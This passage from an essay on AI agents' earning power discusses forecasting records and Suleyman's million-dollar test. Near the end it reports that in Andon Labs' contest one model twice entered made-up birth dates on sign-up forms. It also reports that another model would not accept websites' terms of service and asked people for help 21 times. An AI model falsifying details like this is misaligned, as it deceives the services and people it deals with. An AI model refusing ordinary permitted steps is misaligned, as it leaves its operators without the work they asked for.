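| Theft and manipulation | a | rivals' progress, since attackers improve too | depends on who improves faster |
| Accounts and ownership | h | law, and the operator's choice | little change |

An agent's r depends on how good it is, but its s depends on whether it is better than its rivals. If 100 equally good agents compete for the same $100,000, they win 1% each on average, however good they all are. If they are all very good, they will probably also undercut each other. An agent with a model nobody else can rent is an exception while its lead lasts. Trading profits also depend on how an agent compares with its rivals.

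Adoption depends partly on capability, because firms won't buy from agents that do the work badly. But firms also refuse agents for other reasons, and Amazon and JPMorgan shut them out over identity and liability. The timing of legislation doesn't depend on model releases. The operator's choice is the only part of h that could change overnight, since Ayrey, for example, could give Truth Terminal sole control of a wallet without changing its model.

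### The record of underestimating AI

Sceptics have often expected the successors of weak AI systems to be weak too. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

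Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

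Part of Todd's explanation is that people misread early numbers. If a score doubles every six months, it takes the same time to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. If a forecaster sees a gain of two points and expects two more every six months, the forecast will soon be far too low.

Relying on the fastest forecast would also have been a mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a very rapid rise to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, later revised the figure to about 75%. That is still much faster than most people expected.

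This record is a good reason to doubt that agents will keep making today's mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about income. Unlike solving a mathematics problem, earning money can get harder when rival models improve, and it may require someone to trust the agent with a bank account. If an agent completes 15% of freelance projects, its completion rate can rise at most about sevenfold, but its income could rise much more than that or not at all, depending on what customers do.

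A model that scores well on some tests may still do poor work on others. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the research group Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on real tasks. In Andon Labs' contest, Fable made 11 sales and Astra made none, although an earlier version of Astra leads *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' simulated vending business.

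Todd's economic evidence is mixed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast too little revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion in September, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. This money belongs to the companies, not their models, but it shows that spending on AI can grow faster than forecasters expect, which makes a rapid rise in D more plausible. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

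In the formula, r will probably rise, and c will probably fall for a given piece of work, sooner than most people think. Todd's scores give much less reason to expect similarly early changes in s, a or h.

### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed measuring AI directly by the income it earns. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that language models had nearly passed that test and that a new one should measure what they can do. He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on an online retail platform "in a few months". It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would still approve some decisions, open the bank account and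 sign the contracts.

Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away. In January 2026, two and a half years later, he was still calling it the next big milestone, according to Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026). By then he had added that the AI must make the money legally.

The tech site Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail the test too, and suggested that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds might pass it. At 7% a year the script would need about 34 years, so a strict deadline would rule it out. Luck is harder to rule out. Anyone who stakes $100,000 on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake has a 10% chance of passing in an afternoon, so about ten of every 100 agents that tried this would pass. The 2023 version of the test excludes such bets by requiring a retail platform, but the shorter 2026 version,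 as reported, does not.

The test also needs to define "making $1 million". If sales count, an agent could sell $20 notes for $19 each and take in $1.9 million before its money ran out. The organiser should count the cash left after paying every bill, including the fees for running the model and a fair wage for anyone who helped.

One success would prove little, so the organiser would have to decide on the number of runs in advance and publish them all. Twenty runs would put $2 million at risk. Even if all twenty failed, the true chance of success could be as high as about 15%. Teams of people with the same budget and deadline should compete as well, since a tenfold return in a few months is rare for anyone. Customers shouldn't know which sellers are AI, or the agents may profit from their curiosity about AI. The person who gives approvals should answer only yes or no and keep a record, because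 a few good suggestions at the right moment could be worth most of the million.

A pass under these conditions would be strong evidence that an agent can find customers and serve them reliably. It would show almost nothing about h, because Suleyman leaves the bank account and the signatures to a person. To learn about h, the organiser would have to let the agent spend its winnings without approval and see how much it still had after strangers had tried for a few months to take it.

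Nobody seems to have run the full test. Andon Labs' contest comes closest, with fifteen businesses and sensible rules. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. But each business had a hundredth of Suleyman's budget and about three days, and no human teams took part.

The models in the contest also differed considerably in how they handled the formalities that Suleyman would leave to people. GPT-6.2 Astra would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked people for help 21 times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did more by itself, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

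At the rate of those 77 hours, Fable's five businesses would make about $40,000 in sales in six months, while Suleyman's test requires a profit of $900,000. New businesses can grow, but matching an ordinary seller's 4% would only bring Fable close to breaking even. Felix, the agent with the well-known owner, got much further, with revenue of nearly $200,000.
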